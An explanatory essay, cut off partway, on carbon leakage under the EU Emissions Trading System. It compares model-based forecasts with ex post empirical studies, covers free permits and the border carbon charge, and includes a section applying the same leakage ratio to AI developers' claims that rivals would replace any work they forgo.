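# Forecast and observed carbon leakage, and what the gap implies for AI developers' replacement claims

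## Carbon leakage and the claim that someone else will do it

Carbon leakage occurs when one region's efforts to cut its greenhouse gas emissions cause emissions to rise elsewhere. If the European Union charges its steelmakers for their carbon dioxide emissions, and mills outside the EU win some of their orders as a result, the extra emissions from those mills are leakage. Energy-intensive companies have warned of leakage since the EU began pricing carbon in 2005, usually while asking for relief from the price, and they have received a great deal of it.

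The underlying argument, a common one, is that there is little point in giving something up because someone else will do it instead. Companies that develop advanced AI, including Anthropic, have made versions of this argument about their own work. Carbon leakage is an unusually good case for studying it because economists forecast the size of the effect, and other economists later looked for it in data on trade, investment and emissions.

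### How a carbon price works

A carbon price makes emitters pay for each tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2) they release. A government can set the price through a tax, or it can limit total emissions and let a market set the price, as the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) does. According to the European Commission, the EU caps total emissions from everyone in the system, lowers the cap each year, and issues permits (officially "allowances") to match. Each permit allows its holder to emit one tonne of CO2 or the equivalent in other greenhouse gases. Companies buy permits at auction or from one another, report their emissions, and hand in enough permits to cover them or face heavy fines. If a permit costs €70, a cement company that can avoid a tonne of CO2 for €40 saves money by doing so, while one that would have to spend €100 will buy the permit.

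The system covers power stations, heavy industry such as steel, cement, refining and paper, flights within Europe and, since 2024, large ships. According to ICAP's *EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*, a factsheet from an international forum on carbon markets, it covered 8,704 stationary installations in 2024 and about 35% of the EU's total emissions. Permits sold at auction for an average of €73.43 in 2025, but the price fell to zero in 2007 because the first caps rested on estimates that proved too generous. The recession that began in 2008 then left a surplus of permits that depressed the price for years. A price near zero gives companies no reason to move a factory, so the period in which the system could have caused leakage is much shorter than its age suggests.

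### Two ways for emissions to move

In the trade channel, production moves abroad. If an EU mill emits two tonnes of CO2 for every tonne of steel and permits are at €70, carbon adds €140 to the cost of each tonne of steel. A mill in a country without a carbon price doesn't pay this. The EU mill can raise its price and risk losing customers to imports, or hold its price and accept a thinner margin. Cost pass-through is the share of a cost increase that firms recover through higher prices. In Vivid Economics' *Carbon leakage prospects under Phase III of the EU ETS and beyond* (2014), a study for the British government, the most exposed sector is one whose buyers cannot tell the foreign product from the domestic one, care a lot about price, and already get much of their supply from abroad. Makers of custom goods with loyal customers and small carbon bills are much less exposed. Some of the output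 that an EU plant loses does not reappear in another country, because buyers respond to a higher price partly by using less steel.

Görlach and Zelljadt (2018), in *Forms and Channels of Carbon Leakage*, distinguish production leakage, in which existing foreign plants take over orders, from investment leakage, in which the capacity itself moves. Investment leakage can be slower and need not involve closing anything. An owner may decline to renew an old furnace in Germany and build the next one elsewhere, and the effect may take a decade to show in trade figures.

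The two decisions also depend on different prices. A plant manager deciding how much to produce this month looks at this month's carbon cost. An investor must estimate carbon costs in both places over the life of the plant, and a country with no carbon price today may have one before a new furnace has paid for itself. Because of this difference in time horizon, Thie, Görlach and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of the competitive situation and the carbon leakage risk*, expect national targets under the Paris Agreement to influence investment but have little effect on day-to-day output.

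Carbon can leak through energy prices even if no industry relocates. When Europe burns less coal, oil and gas, world demand falls, fuel gets cheaper, and buyers in countries without a carbon price use more of it. How much more depends on how far fuel owners cut production. There is no leakage through this channel if they leave in the ground all the fuel Europe stops buying, but if they keep selling the same quantity, the price falls until other buyers burn all of that fuel.

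The European Commission's definition of carbon leakage mentions only companies that relocate production, and a steelmaker can base a request for relief only on that kind of leakage. Exempting a mill from the carbon price may keep its orders in Europe, but it prevents coal from getting cheaper abroad only to the extent that the mill keeps burning coal. A forecast that adds leakage from relocation to leakage from cheaper coal therefore overstates what an exemption would achieve.

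### Free permits and the border charge

The EU's main remedy has been free allocation, which gives companies emissions permits at no charge. Nearly all permits were free in the first years. Since 2013 auctions have been the default, and power generators mostly have to buy their permits, but industry still gets a large share of its permits free. López Hernández explains in *Free allocation in the EU emissions trading system*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that a plant's full allocation equals its output multiplied by a benchmark, which is the average emissions per tonne of product at the most efficient 10% of plants. Sectors on the Commission's carbon leakage list get the full amount, and others get 30% of it or less.

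A plant that receives free permits still has a reason to cut emissions, because it can sell a permit for each tonne it cuts. Free permits also reward it for producing in Europe, because more output brings more permits and a plant that moved abroad would lose them. However, Vivid Economics noted that allocating permits in proportion to output reduces the effective carbon price. Steel stays cheap, so its buyers have less reason to economise on it.

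Based on figures in the European Commission's *The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*, the free permits for 2013 to 2025 were worth about €255 billion, nearly as much as the €270 billion that auctions have raised since 2013.

In 2026 the EU began to replace free permits in some sectors with the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), a charge on the carbon in certain imports. Importers of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers and hydrogen must buy certificates at a price that mirrors the ETS price. As the charge phases in, EU producers of the same goods lose their free permits, keeping 97.5% of their allocation in 2026, 51.5% in 2030 and none from 2034. According to ICAP, importers have until 30 September 2027 to hand in certificates for 2.5% of the emissions in the goods they brought in during 2026. Silva (2026) reports in *EU industrial emissions fall as Commission outlines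 proposed CBAM extension* that these sectors received about 54% of all free permits in 2021–2025. A foreign manufacturer can avoid the charge by shipping a washing machine instead of the steel, so the Commission has proposed extending it to 180 downstream products from 2028. The charge also does not protect EU companies that compete in markets outside Europe.

Free permits are still disputed. In November 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed on about 121 million free permits for energy-intensive sectors at risk of leakage, according to The Brussels Times' *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances* (2026). At the average 2025 auction price, they would be worth almost €9 billion. Days later, a leaked compromise on the wider reform of the system included concessions on free permits that environmental groups opposed, according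 to Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026).

### The leakage ratio

The IPCC (2007), the UN's climate science panel, defines leakage as a ratio:

L = rise in emissions outside the region ÷ fall in emissions inside it

Suppose a carbon price cuts emissions inside the region by 100 million tonnes and raises them by 12 million tonnes elsewhere. Then the leakage rate, L, is 12%, and world emissions fall by 88 million tonnes. In general, the net cut equals the cut inside the region multiplied by (1 − L).

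| Cut inside (million tonnes) | Change outside (million tonnes) | L | Net change in world emissions (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −5 | −5% | −105 |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | −100 |
| 100 | +12 | 12% | −88 |
| 100 | +100 | 100% | 0 |
| 100 | +120 | 120% | +20 |

Both parts of the ratio are differences from what would have happened without the policy, which nobody observes. A rise in EU steel imports caused by a building boom in Spain or a glut in China is not leakage, but it looks the same in the trade statistics.

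At 100% leakage, the policy has moved emissions without reducing them, and above 100% it has increased them. Leakage that high is possible, though typical model results are far lower (15–25% in the models that Elliott and Fullerton cite). *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), a review of 64 studies, cites work on US electricity by Daubanes and co-authors, who estimated leakage at 42% and warned that the full total might exceed 100%. American power stations had switched from coal to gas, while US coal exports and world gas production both grew.

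A ratio below zero means that emissions outside the region fall too. Economists have found several ways this negative leakage could happen. Baylis, Fullerton and Karney (2014), in *Negative Leakage*, built a model with two sectors and raised the carbon tax in one of them. Consumers shift towards the other sector's product, which is ordinary leakage. But the taxed sector also replaces carbon with clean inputs, for instance by investing in wind turbines. If the capital and labour for this come from the other sector, that sector shrinks and emits less. Elliott and Fullerton then tested the idea in a model with many countries and goods. They found that the sign of the leakage depended on how easily consumers can switch to the untaxed product compared with how easily firms can switch from carbon to labour or capital.

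The other routes involve companies and technology. In *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021) consider a multinational whose foreign plants cannot easily replace its European ones. A carbon price in Europe raises the company's costs and prices everywhere, so it sells less and its foreign plants also emit less. The company might also develop cleaner equipment for its European sites and install it worldwide. Something similar seems to have happened in Japan. In a study that Chen and colleagues review, companies under the Tokyo and Saitama carbon markets also cut emissions at sites outside those markets.

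Even when one industry's leakage ratio is positive, the leaked emissions may not add to the world total. Thie and colleagues explain that this depends on the emissions limits in the country where production moves. If steel production moves to a country with a strict and binding limit on its national emissions, that country has to offset each extra tonne with cuts elsewhere in its economy. If the country has no emissions target, or a limit too loose to constrain emissions, the extra tonnes are a net addition. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, most developing countries had no binding limit. Nearly every country now has some sort of target, though the targets vary widely in strength.

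### When output and emissions leak at different rates

Companies that complain of leakage usually mean lost business, which is different from carbon leakage. Vivid Economics uses "output leakage" for the rise in production outside the region divided by the fall inside it, and "carbon leakage" for the same ratio calculated for emissions. The two ratios differ when foreign plants emit more or less per unit of output than domestic ones.

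In a hypothetical example, EU mills that emit 2 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel cut production by 10 million tonnes, which saves 20 million tonnes of CO2. Foreign mills produce 6 million tonnes more, so output leakage is 60%. If the foreign mills emit 2.5 tonnes per tonne of steel, their emissions rise by 15 million tonnes and carbon leakage is 75%. Carbon leakage would be 105% if they emitted 3.5 tonnes and 30% if they emitted 1 tonne. If the remaining EU mills also fit cleaner equipment that saves another 10 million tonnes of CO2, carbon leakage with foreign mills at 2.5 tonnes falls from 75% to 50% (15 divided by 30), although the EU loses the same amount of business.

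A sector can therefore lose a lot of trade while the climate policy still achieves most of its intended cut in emissions. This is why Vivid Economics criticised the EU's test of trade exposure for leaving out how carbon-intensive the foreign producers were.

### The same ratio for AI developers

A replacement claim is the claim that if one actor abstains, others will do much the same thing. It fits the same form:

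R = activity others add because one actor abstains ÷ activity that actor gives up

If a developer cancels training runs that would have used 100 units of computing power, and its rivals use 12 more units because of that decision, the replacement ratio R is 12% and total use falls by 88 units. A developer who says that holding back would change nothing is claiming an R close to 100%. An R above 100% would mean that restraint increased total use, perhaps because rivals saw an opening and sped up, while a negative R would mean that rivals held back too.

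Much of the vocabulary of carbon leakage also applies to AI developers. If a developer stops, its customers can take their business to a rival, as in the trade channel. The chips it no longer buys and the engineers it no longer employs become cheaper for everyone else, as coal does. Rivals need time to build new data centres, so R might be low over six months and high over five years. The counterpart to the foreign mill's emissions per tonne is how dangerous the rivals' work is compared with the work it replaces. The claim that "others would do it, and less carefully" therefore needs separate evidence that others would do the work and that they would be less careful.

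AI development has no unit equivalent to a tonne of CO2, which does the same damage wherever it is emitted. R for the same decision could differ depending on whether it is measured in computing power, model releases or months of progress, so a replacement claim is hard to check unless the developer specifies which measure it is using.

Steelmakers stood to gain from a high estimate of L because it helped them get free permits. AI developers have a similar interest in a high estimate of R, which makes going ahead look harmless. Even if the steelmakers overstated their case, regulators and the public should not automatically discount what developers say. An interested party can be right, and a forecast can miss for innocent reasons. For example, the free permits may themselves have prevented the leakage that companies warned about. Any discount has to depend on how much of the gap between forecast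 and observed leakage was error, and on whether the people who stood to gain made that error.

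## How economic models forecast leakage

An ex ante forecast is an estimate that economists make before a policy takes effect. Nearly all ex ante forecasts of carbon leakage come from computer models. The modeller describes an economy or an industry in equations, adds a carbon price, and compares emissions with and without it. A general equilibrium model covers the whole economy and lets prices adjust until supply equals demand in every market. A partial equilibrium model covers one market, such as cement, in more detail and holds the rest of the economy fixed.

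### Modelling the whole economy

A general equilibrium forecast starts with data on the world economy in a single year. Most modellers take this data from the Global Trade Analysis Project (GTAP), a database of production, consumption and trade between countries. They write equations for how households, governments and companies respond to prices, then choose the numbers in those equations so that the model reproduces the data when there is no carbon price.

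The modeller then adds the policy, usually by setting a limit on emissions in one region and using the model to calculate the carbon price that would achieve it. In a 2003 study that Vivid Economics reviewed, Kuik and Gerlagh calculated the price each region would need to meet its Kyoto target. The prices were $17 per tonne of CO2 for the EU, $28 for Japan and $3.50 for the United States, and they forecast leakage of 11–15%.

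The carbon price makes EU steel more expensive, so buyers move some orders to foreign mills. Those mills need more coal and labour, while European power stations need less coal, so fuel prices and wages change too. The computer adjusts all the prices together until supply equals demand again in every market. The modeller then adds up emissions in each region and divides the rise outside the EU by the fall inside it to get the leakage ratio, L.

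How many orders move depends heavily on the Armington elasticity, a number that the modeller has to supply. It measures how readily buyers switch between EU steel and foreign steel. Most of these models treat EU steel and Chinese steel as similar but not identical products, an approach that the economist Paul Armington proposed in 1969. At an elasticity of 2, a 1% rise in the relative price of EU steel reduces its sales by about 2% relative to sales of foreign steel. *Measurement Error and Counterfactuals in Quantitative Trade and Spatial Models* (2023) uses a simple Armington model as an example, in which a modeller needs only today's trade flows and this elasticity to predict how trade responds to a change in trade costs.

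Suppose EU buyers purchase 80 million tonnes of steel a year from EU mills and 20 million from foreign mills, and that making each tonne emits 2 tonnes of CO2. A carbon price makes EU steel 10% more expensive than foreign steel. Suppose also that total demand stays at 100 million tonnes, and that the carbon price cuts another 60 million tonnes of CO2 at EU power stations without any leakage. The ratio of EU to foreign sales starts at 4 and falls to 4 ÷ 1.1^σ, where σ is the elasticity. If σ is 2, the ratio falls to 3.31. Foreign mills sell 3.2 million tonnes more steel and emit 6.4 million tonnes more CO2. EU emissions fall by 66.4 million tonnes, so L is about 10%.

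| Armington elasticity (σ) | Steel orders that move abroad (million tonnes) | Rise in CO2 outside (million tonnes) | Fall in CO2 inside (million tonnes) | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 | 6.4 | 66.4 | 10% |
| 4 | 6.8 | 13.6 | 73.6 | 18% |
| 8 | 14.9 | 29.8 | 89.8 | 33% |

Every row uses the same carbon price and the same mills. Only the assumption about buyers differs, and changing it more than triples the leakage forecast.

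Published models show the same sensitivity. Vivid Economics cites a 2009 study by Monjon and Quirion in which leakage was 4.5% with low elasticities (1.5 for cement, 2 for steel and aluminium) and 11.4% with high ones (3 for cement, 3.5 for aluminium, 5 for steel). Branger and Quirion (2013), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, pooled 310 estimates from 25 modelling studies and found that using high elasticities instead of low ones raised estimated leakage by about 3.4 percentage points. For estimates without a border charge, their regression implies an increase of about 5.4 points. Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant effect when they compared studies, but few of the estimates in their sample came from tests of high or low elasticities.

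Branger and Quirion could only label the elasticities "high" or "low" because most of the studies did not state the values they used. Ministers and journalists who read those studies could not have checked one of the most important assumptions behind the forecasts.

### Other assumptions that move the forecast

General equilibrium models also include leakage through cheaper fuel, which Branger and Quirion say is generally the larger channel. Its size depends on how far the modeller assumes fuel owners will cut production when prices fall. In work by Carbone that Vivid Economics reviewed, leakage ranged from −9% to 28%, depending partly on this assumption and partly on how easily companies could replace energy with other inputs. In *Economic and environmental effects of unilateral climate actions* (2014), changing the elasticities of substitution was also enough to turn leakage from positive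 to negative.

Some common assumptions lower leakage forecasts. Chen and colleagues note that modellers often assume capital cannot move between countries, which rules out investment leakage. They also cite the economist Justin Caron, who argues that trade elasticities estimated from past data tightly limit how much leakage a general equilibrium model can produce.

Forecast leakage is much lower when more countries price carbon, because production has fewer places to go. Using their pooled results, Branger and Quirion predicted that a 20% cut in emissions would cause leakage of 17% if Europe acted alone, 12% if the other industrialised countries except Russia joined in, and 10% if China did too. The 95% confidence interval for Europe alone was wide, from 7% to 27%. Chen and colleagues cite a model by Paroussos and co-authors in which leakage through trade fell from 28% to 3% once China joined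 the EU's effort.

Modellers disagree on whether a more ambitious target raises L. Branger and Quirion compare two models of Europe cutting its emissions by 10%, 20% and 30%. As the target rises, L falls from 32% to 29% and then 27% in one model, but rises from 15.3% to 17.9% and then 21% in the other. Total leaked emissions grow with the target in both models, but L rises only if they grow proportionally faster than the cut inside Europe.

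*Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (2020) uses a general equilibrium model to forecast leakage from a national carbon tax in Denmark. The forecast rate is unusually high, at around 70%, because of EU climate policy. An EU-wide cap can have this effect because permits that Danish companies no longer need remain available to emitters in other member states. The Danish figure is therefore a poor guide to leakage when the whole EU prices carbon.

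### Modelling companies that compete

General equilibrium models usually group cement with glass, bricks and other mineral products. Economists studying cement alone tend to use partial equilibrium models, many of which rest on a theory of competition that Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. In this theory, each company chooses how much to produce based on what its rivals produce, and total output determines the price. If a carbon price raises one company's costs, it produces less. The market price rises, its rivals produce more, and their extra output brings the price partway back down. The model reaches equilibrium when no company could earn more by changing its output.

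If nine companies sell identical cement and a carbon price adds €30 to the cost of each tonne made in the EU, then in the simplest version of Cournot's model the market price rises by €30 × (number of EU companies) ÷ (total number of companies + 1). Each company's sales then rise or fall with its margin, say by 10,000 tonnes for every euro per tonne.

If eight of the nine companies are in the EU, the price rises by €24, so cost pass-through is 80%. Each EU company absorbs the remaining €6 and sells 60,000 tonnes less, a total loss of 480,000 tonnes. The foreign company earns €24 more on each tonne and sells 240,000 tonnes more, replacing half of the lost EU output.

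If only five of the companies are in the EU, the price rises by €15 and pass-through is 50%. The EU companies produce 750,000 tonnes less and the four foreign ones produce 600,000 tonnes more, so output leakage is 80%. With more foreign competitors, EU companies recover less of their costs and a larger share of their lost output moves abroad. Output leakage in this version of the model equals the number of foreign companies divided by that number plus one, so it approaches 100% as the number of foreign companies grows, whatever the carbon price.

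Vivid Economics and the consultancy Ecofys used a more elaborate model of this kind. For the industries they examined most closely, they collected data on prices, production costs and the market shares of individual plants. They set a parameter for how aggressively companies compete so that the model's profit margins matched real ones. They then added the carbon cost, recalculated each producer's output and converted the changes in output into emissions. For fertilisers, output leakage was 93% and foreign producers emitted 19% more per tonne than EU ones, so carbon leakage was 111% (0.93 × 1.19).

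Vivid Economics tested gaps of €5, €15, €30 and €50 per tonne between the carbon price in the EU and the price elsewhere, for about two dozen industries. EU permits cost around €4.50 at the time. At €15, output fell by around 20% in some of the industries modelled in full detail. Most of the UK industries in this group lost between 5% and 25% of their output, but cement lost about half. At €50, the UK stopped producing cement and nitrogen fertiliser altogether in the model, although Vivid Economics warned that the model was unreliable for changes this large. The Boston Consulting Group had also forecast in 2008 that a high carbon price would end cement production. Makers of concrete products lost very little output even at €50.

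According to the study's summary, companies passed on 80–100% of their carbon costs. The detailed results vary more, with most industries passing on between about 50% and 100%. Container glass producers passed on 65% and cement producers 82%. Aluminium producers passed on the least, less than 20%, because the EU supplies only 8% of the world's aluminium and has little influence over the price.

At a carbon price of €15 per tonne of CO2, cement makers lost about half their gross profit margin even after passing on 82% of the carbon cost. That cost was more than 10% of the price of cement and much larger than the industry's average gross profit margin. Carbon leakage was between 75% and 125% for cement and flat steel, compared with 10–30% for malt and oil refining.

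### Why Vivid Economics called its results upper bounds

Vivid Economics said that its figures were upper bounds. It assumed that companies would not reduce their emissions per tonne, that electricity would get no cleaner, and that no competing country would price carbon. It also left out free permits and all other forms of protection. The results described where each industry would end up after years or decades of adjustment, so the effects in any given year would be smaller.

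Two features of the model pushed the figures up further. It treated foreign and domestic products as identical, which they often are not. It also used profit margins from a period of weak demand, when companies with idle plants were competing hard for orders. In this kind of model, thin margins imply fierce competition, which drives output leakage towards 100%. Data from the middle of an economic cycle would have produced lower leakage estimates.

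Vivid Economics considered the missing emissions cuts to be the largest source of bias. In its example, carbon leakage falls from 125% to 66% when EU companies cut their emissions per tonne by 10%. The study left such cuts out because there were no reliable estimates for each industry. A few other omissions, such as the emissions from shipping extra imports, made the leakage estimates too low, but Vivid Economics expected these to matter less.

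The high figures for cement and steel are therefore for a scenario in which Europe gives its industry no protection and the industry makes no attempt to cut its emissions. Neither condition was true under the EU ETS. The figures are still useful for comparing industries, since cement is clearly more exposed than malt, but they don't predict what the actual policy would do.

The Carbon Trust, a British organisation that works on cutting emissions, made a milder forecast in *EU ETS impacts on profitability and trade*, which drew on research from 2007. The Trust examined 159 UK manufacturing activities and found that 23, together making up around 1% of the economy, were highly exposed to carbon costs. It forecast that EU cement and steel producers could lose up to 8% of their market share to overseas production. This figure was near the top of its range because it combined central carbon prices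 with the highest sensitivity of trade to price.

The Carbon Trust also thought that total leakage by 2020 was unlikely to exceed 1% of EU emissions. This figure is a share of all EU emissions, whereas a leakage ratio of 14% or 80% is a share of the emissions cut by the policy. If a policy cut EU emissions by 10%, leakage equal to 1% of EU emissions would give an L of 10%.

In the Carbon Trust's scenarios, companies that passed on the full carbon cost lost sales to imports. Those that got most of their permits free still made more money than before, despite losing market share.

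### The range of forecasts

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues describe general equilibrium forecasts as running from below zero to as high as 100%. Most lie in a much narrower band.

| Review | Forecasts | Range of L | Typical L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid Economics | General equilibrium models | −17% to 33% | Mostly 5–15% |
| Vivid Economics | Partial equilibrium models, mainly of cement and steel | 0% to 100% | No clear centre |
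| Branger and Quirion | 25 studies from 2004–2012, without border charges | 2% to 41% | Mostly 5–25%, mean 14% |
| Chen and colleagues | 25 studies of emissions trading systems | −8% to 90% | Mean 27% |

The lowest figure in the table, −17%, comes from a model by Gerlagh and Kuik in which clean technology spreads from countries that price carbon to those that do not. Adding a border charge lowers the forecasts, from a mean of 14% to 6% in Branger and Quirion's sample. Some leakage usually remained in the general equilibrium models, probably because a border charge does not affect leakage through fuel prices.

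The averages differ partly because the reviews cover different sectors and regions. More than a third of the modelling studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed focus on the energy sector, and several concern a single American state or group of states. A power company in one of these states can avoid a carbon price more easily than a European steelmaker can, because electricity can flow in from the state next door.

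The two reviews also disagree about which type of model gives higher leakage. Branger and Quirion found that, other things being equal, general equilibrium forecasts without border charges were about 6 percentage points higher than the rest. They suggested this was because general equilibrium models include leakage through fuel prices and most partial equilibrium models do not. Chen and colleagues found that general equilibrium forecasts were 17 points lower. The partial equilibrium studies in their sample often covered energy or a single very carbon-intensive industry, where leakage is likely to be high. Only five of Branger and Quirion's 25 studies used partial equilibrium models, so their comparison is based on little evidence.

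The pattern is clearer for lost business. Carbone and Rivers (2017) point out in *The Impacts of Unilateral Climate Policy on Competitiveness* that competitiveness has no precise economic definition in this debate. Modellers usually measure it by output. In Branger and Quirion's sample, energy-intensive industries typically lost up to 3% of output in general equilibrium models and 8–15% in partial equilibrium models. An industry association could therefore choose a partial equilibrium study and accurately quote a much larger loss.

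The leakage ratio can also be very high for cement but modest for the whole economy. Suppose a carbon price cuts EU emissions by 100 million tonnes, with 10 million coming from heavy industry and 90 million from power stations and all other sources. If leakage is 80% in heavy industry and 5% elsewhere, emissions outside the EU rise by 8 million plus 4.5 million tonnes. L for the whole policy is then 12.5%, close to the middle of the general equilibrium forecasts. This is the relevant figure when deciding whether the EU should price carbon at all, while the 80% figure is relevant to whether cement makers need protection.

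The general equilibrium forecasts agree fairly well, but this is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it looks. Nearly all of those in Branger and Quirion's sample used versions of the GTAP database, and 14 of the 25 studies came from one journal special issue. Branger and Quirion also noted that modellers compare their results with published ones and can adjust their settings, which may make the estimates more similar. If the shared data or the usual elasticities were wrong, most of the forecasts would be wrong in the same direction.

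## What studies of actual carbon prices found

An ex post study uses data recorded after a policy took effect. To estimate what would have happened without the carbon price, economists use a comparison group of companies, products or countries not subject to it. If, for example, companies in the EU ETS cut their European emissions by 12% and similar companies outside it cut theirs by 4%, economists attribute the 8-percentage-point difference to the ETS. To look for leakage, they make the same kind of comparison for imports, foreign investment or emissions abroad.

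This method misses anything that affects both groups equally. Power stations pass the cost of their permits on to all their customers, so comparing two European companies cannot detect leakage caused by higher electricity prices. It also cannot detect leakage caused by lower world coal and oil prices, because these reach every buyer. Most ex post studies therefore measure only leakage from production that moves.

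### Studies that found no leakage

Naegele and Zaklan (2017), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, looked for leakage in trade statistics. They combined the EU's ETS records with GTAP, the database behind most general equilibrium forecasts. For manufactured goods, they calculated the value of trade and its embodied carbon, the CO2 emitted in making the goods. They then tested whether tighter carbon regulation went with higher imports or lower exports, using four measures of tightness. They looked at both each country's overall trade balance and trade between pairs of countries, and found no evidence of leakage.

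The main weakness of Naegele and Zaklan's study is that its data cover 2004–2011, as noted in *Firms' Supply Chain Adaptation to Carbon Taxes* (Coster, di Giovanni and Mejean, 2025), which did find leakage in later data. The ETS put little pressure on companies in those years. Even in the phase after the 2007 price collapse, they got about 90% of their permits free.

Studies of single industries found similar results. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite work by Branger and co-authors on cement and steel, and by Sartor on aluminium, that found no sign of the ETS increasing net imports. According to Chen and colleagues, Branger's team concluded that demand in Europe and abroad influenced trade in cement and steel more than the permit price did, and Sartor concluded that electricity prices mattered more for aluminium. These results carry some weight because forecasters had singled out cement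 and steel as the most exposed industries. But nearly every large European cement plant is in the ETS, so economists have no obvious comparison group. They have to test whether imports rise after the permit price does, and a few years of low prices provide little evidence.

Colmer and co-authors had a better comparison group. They used administrative records to compare French manufacturers in the ETS with others too small to qualify. In the second trading phase, which ended in 2012, the regulated companies cut their emissions by 8–12% relative to the others, with no loss of jobs or value added. Coster and colleagues report that Colmer's team also found no change in the regulated companies' imports and attributed this to the companies' ability to innovate. A study with records from France, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom found a cut in emissions of about 10%. These cuts make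 the absence of leakage more informative, because if the ETS had not reduced emissions in Europe, there would have been nothing to leak.

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues studied multinationals, where leakage should be easiest because a company that already has factories in Germany and Turkey can shift production from one to the other without building anything. They used a survey by the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit that collects emissions data for investors, in which companies report their emissions by country or region. The sample covered 2007 to 2014 and included 1,122 multinationals, 261 of which owned sites in the ETS.

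The researchers calculated the share of each company's worldwide emissions that came from Europe. Leakage would make this share fall faster at companies in the ETS than at the rest. The difference was close to zero in all 12 versions of the test, including those limited to manufacturers in sectors that the European Commission considers at risk. Companies with operations in countries with weak climate policies did not shift emissions significantly more than others did.

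The companies reported their own emissions, so the figures could be wrong. The researchers compared the European figures with emissions that independent auditors had verified, and the two were closely correlated (0.88). They had no equivalent check on emissions elsewhere.

A study can miss leakage if its data are too noisy, so Dechezleprêtre and colleagues calculated how much leakage they could rule out. They took the largest fall in the European share consistent with their data, between about 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points a year depending on the sample. They assumed all of it came from emissions moving abroad, and divided the resulting tonnage by the total cut that ETS companies made in Europe. The result ranged from 6.4% to 14.4%, so they say they can rule out leakage above 14%.

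That bound divides by the total cut, which includes reductions that companies made for other reasons, such as the recession. A leakage ratio counts only reductions that the policy caused, which the researchers estimated separately at 0.4–0.5 million tonnes per company per year. Dividing by this smaller figure raises the upper bound to very roughly 20–40%.

Relative to other multinationals, the ETS companies' emissions outside Europe rose by an estimated 0.02 to 0.11 million tonnes a year, depending on the estimate. None of these increases is statistically distinguishable from zero, but at face value they imply a leakage ratio of 6–21%. The study is good evidence against wholesale relocation within multinationals, but much weaker evidence against leakage of 10% or 20%.

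It also covers only leakage within a company. If a Turkish steelmaker takes customers from a German one, neither company's European share has to change. And permits were cheap for most of the period, falling from €24 in 2008 to €4 in 2013.

### Studies that found leakage

Coster and colleagues studied the companies that buy carbon-intensive goods. A maker of car parts does not need permits, but it pays more for European steel if the steelmaker passes on its carbon costs. French producer prices for goods covered by the ETS rose relative to those for other goods after the system began.

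The researchers used customs records showing what French manufacturers imported from each country between 2000 and 2019. They separated products covered by the ETS when made in Europe, such as steel, cement and glass, from those not covered, and compared imports of the two kinds from countries outside the system. If French companies were buying more of everything from China, imports of both kinds would grow at similar rates. Leakage would make imports of the regulated products grow faster.

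By 2019, regulated products from outside the ETS had grown by 14% as a share of imports, relative to unregulated ones. Coster and colleagues apply this increase to a starting point of 29.7% and conclude that the non-EU share of regulated imports rose to 34%. The 4.3-point rise is therefore an estimate of the ETS's effect, not a change observed in the customs data. It mostly describes large importers, because the starting point gives more weight to companies that import more. With a simple average across companies, the share starts at 8.7% and rises by 1.3 points.

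French companies also found new suppliers. The probability that a company imported a given regulated product from a given country outside the ETS rose from 10.5% to 14%.

The effect grew from one trading phase to the next as the rules tightened, which is consistent with leakage. Coster and colleagues say in one passage that it became statistically significant in 2013, and in another that it did so in the second trading phase, which they date to 2009–2012. Controlling for yearly changes in each buyer's industry halved the estimates but left them significant. Their model, simulated with a carbon price of €100, also produced a shift of about the observed size.

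Swings in energy prices may explain part of the result, because refineries are in the ETS and the list of regulated products therefore includes everything that customs officers classify as mineral fuels and oils. Coster and colleagues also compared regulated products from outside the ETS with the same products from inside it. The trends were similar, but in 2011 France raised the threshold at which companies had to declare imports from the EU, from €150,000 a year to €460,000. Many small purchases from countries like Germany and Italy then disappeared from the records, which makes imports from elsewhere look more important than they were. The researchers adjusted for this break by measuring later changes from 2011.

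Their result is compatible with that of Colmer's team. Only 268 of the 62,525 manufacturers in their 2004 data were in the ETS, and the companies that switched suppliers were outside it. The few companies inside it seem, if anything, to have become less likely to import regulated products from outside. A study of steelmakers' own imports would not show their customers switching to Turkish steel. Naegele and Zaklan's trade statistics would, but their data end before most of the growth that Coster and colleagues found.

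Känzig, Marenz and Olbert (2024), in *Carbon Leakage to Developing Countries*, studied multinationals' subsidiaries in Africa. Emissions data for individual subsidiaries are mostly unavailable, so they located each one and used estimates of all emissions in the surrounding square, about 11 kilometres on each side. Their main sample covers 4,519 subsidiaries of 776 multinationals from 2010 to 2019.

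They measured how exposed each multinational was to European carbon prices, based on where in Europe it held its assets before 2010. The ETS price is the same in every country, but in 2019 it applied to 21% of emissions in France and about 50% in Norway, and some countries also have their own carbon tax. When a company's exposure rose by one standard deviation (about €7 per tonne of CO2), emissions around its African subsidiaries rose by more than 2%. The effect was stronger in African countries with weaker environmental policies.

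A simpler test, comparing French-owned and German-owned subsidiaries in Africa, gave a similar figure. After France introduced a carbon tax in 2014 and Germany did not, emissions around the French-owned subsidiaries grew about 2.4% more. Taxes like this one mainly apply to emitters outside the ETS, so the study covers European carbon pricing in general and does not isolate the effect of the ETS.

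The emissions data are the weak point. Many of the subsidiaries are in capitals and large coastal cities, where a square contains the emissions of thousands of other businesses and households. The local figures are also estimates. The database's compilers divide national totals according to where people, roads and companies are, so the figure for a square can rise without any change at the subsidiary. Känzig and colleagues checked the data against satellite images of night-time lights and found a correlation of about 0.67. The correlation with Climate TRACE, another emissions dataset that draws partly on satellites, was only 0.4.

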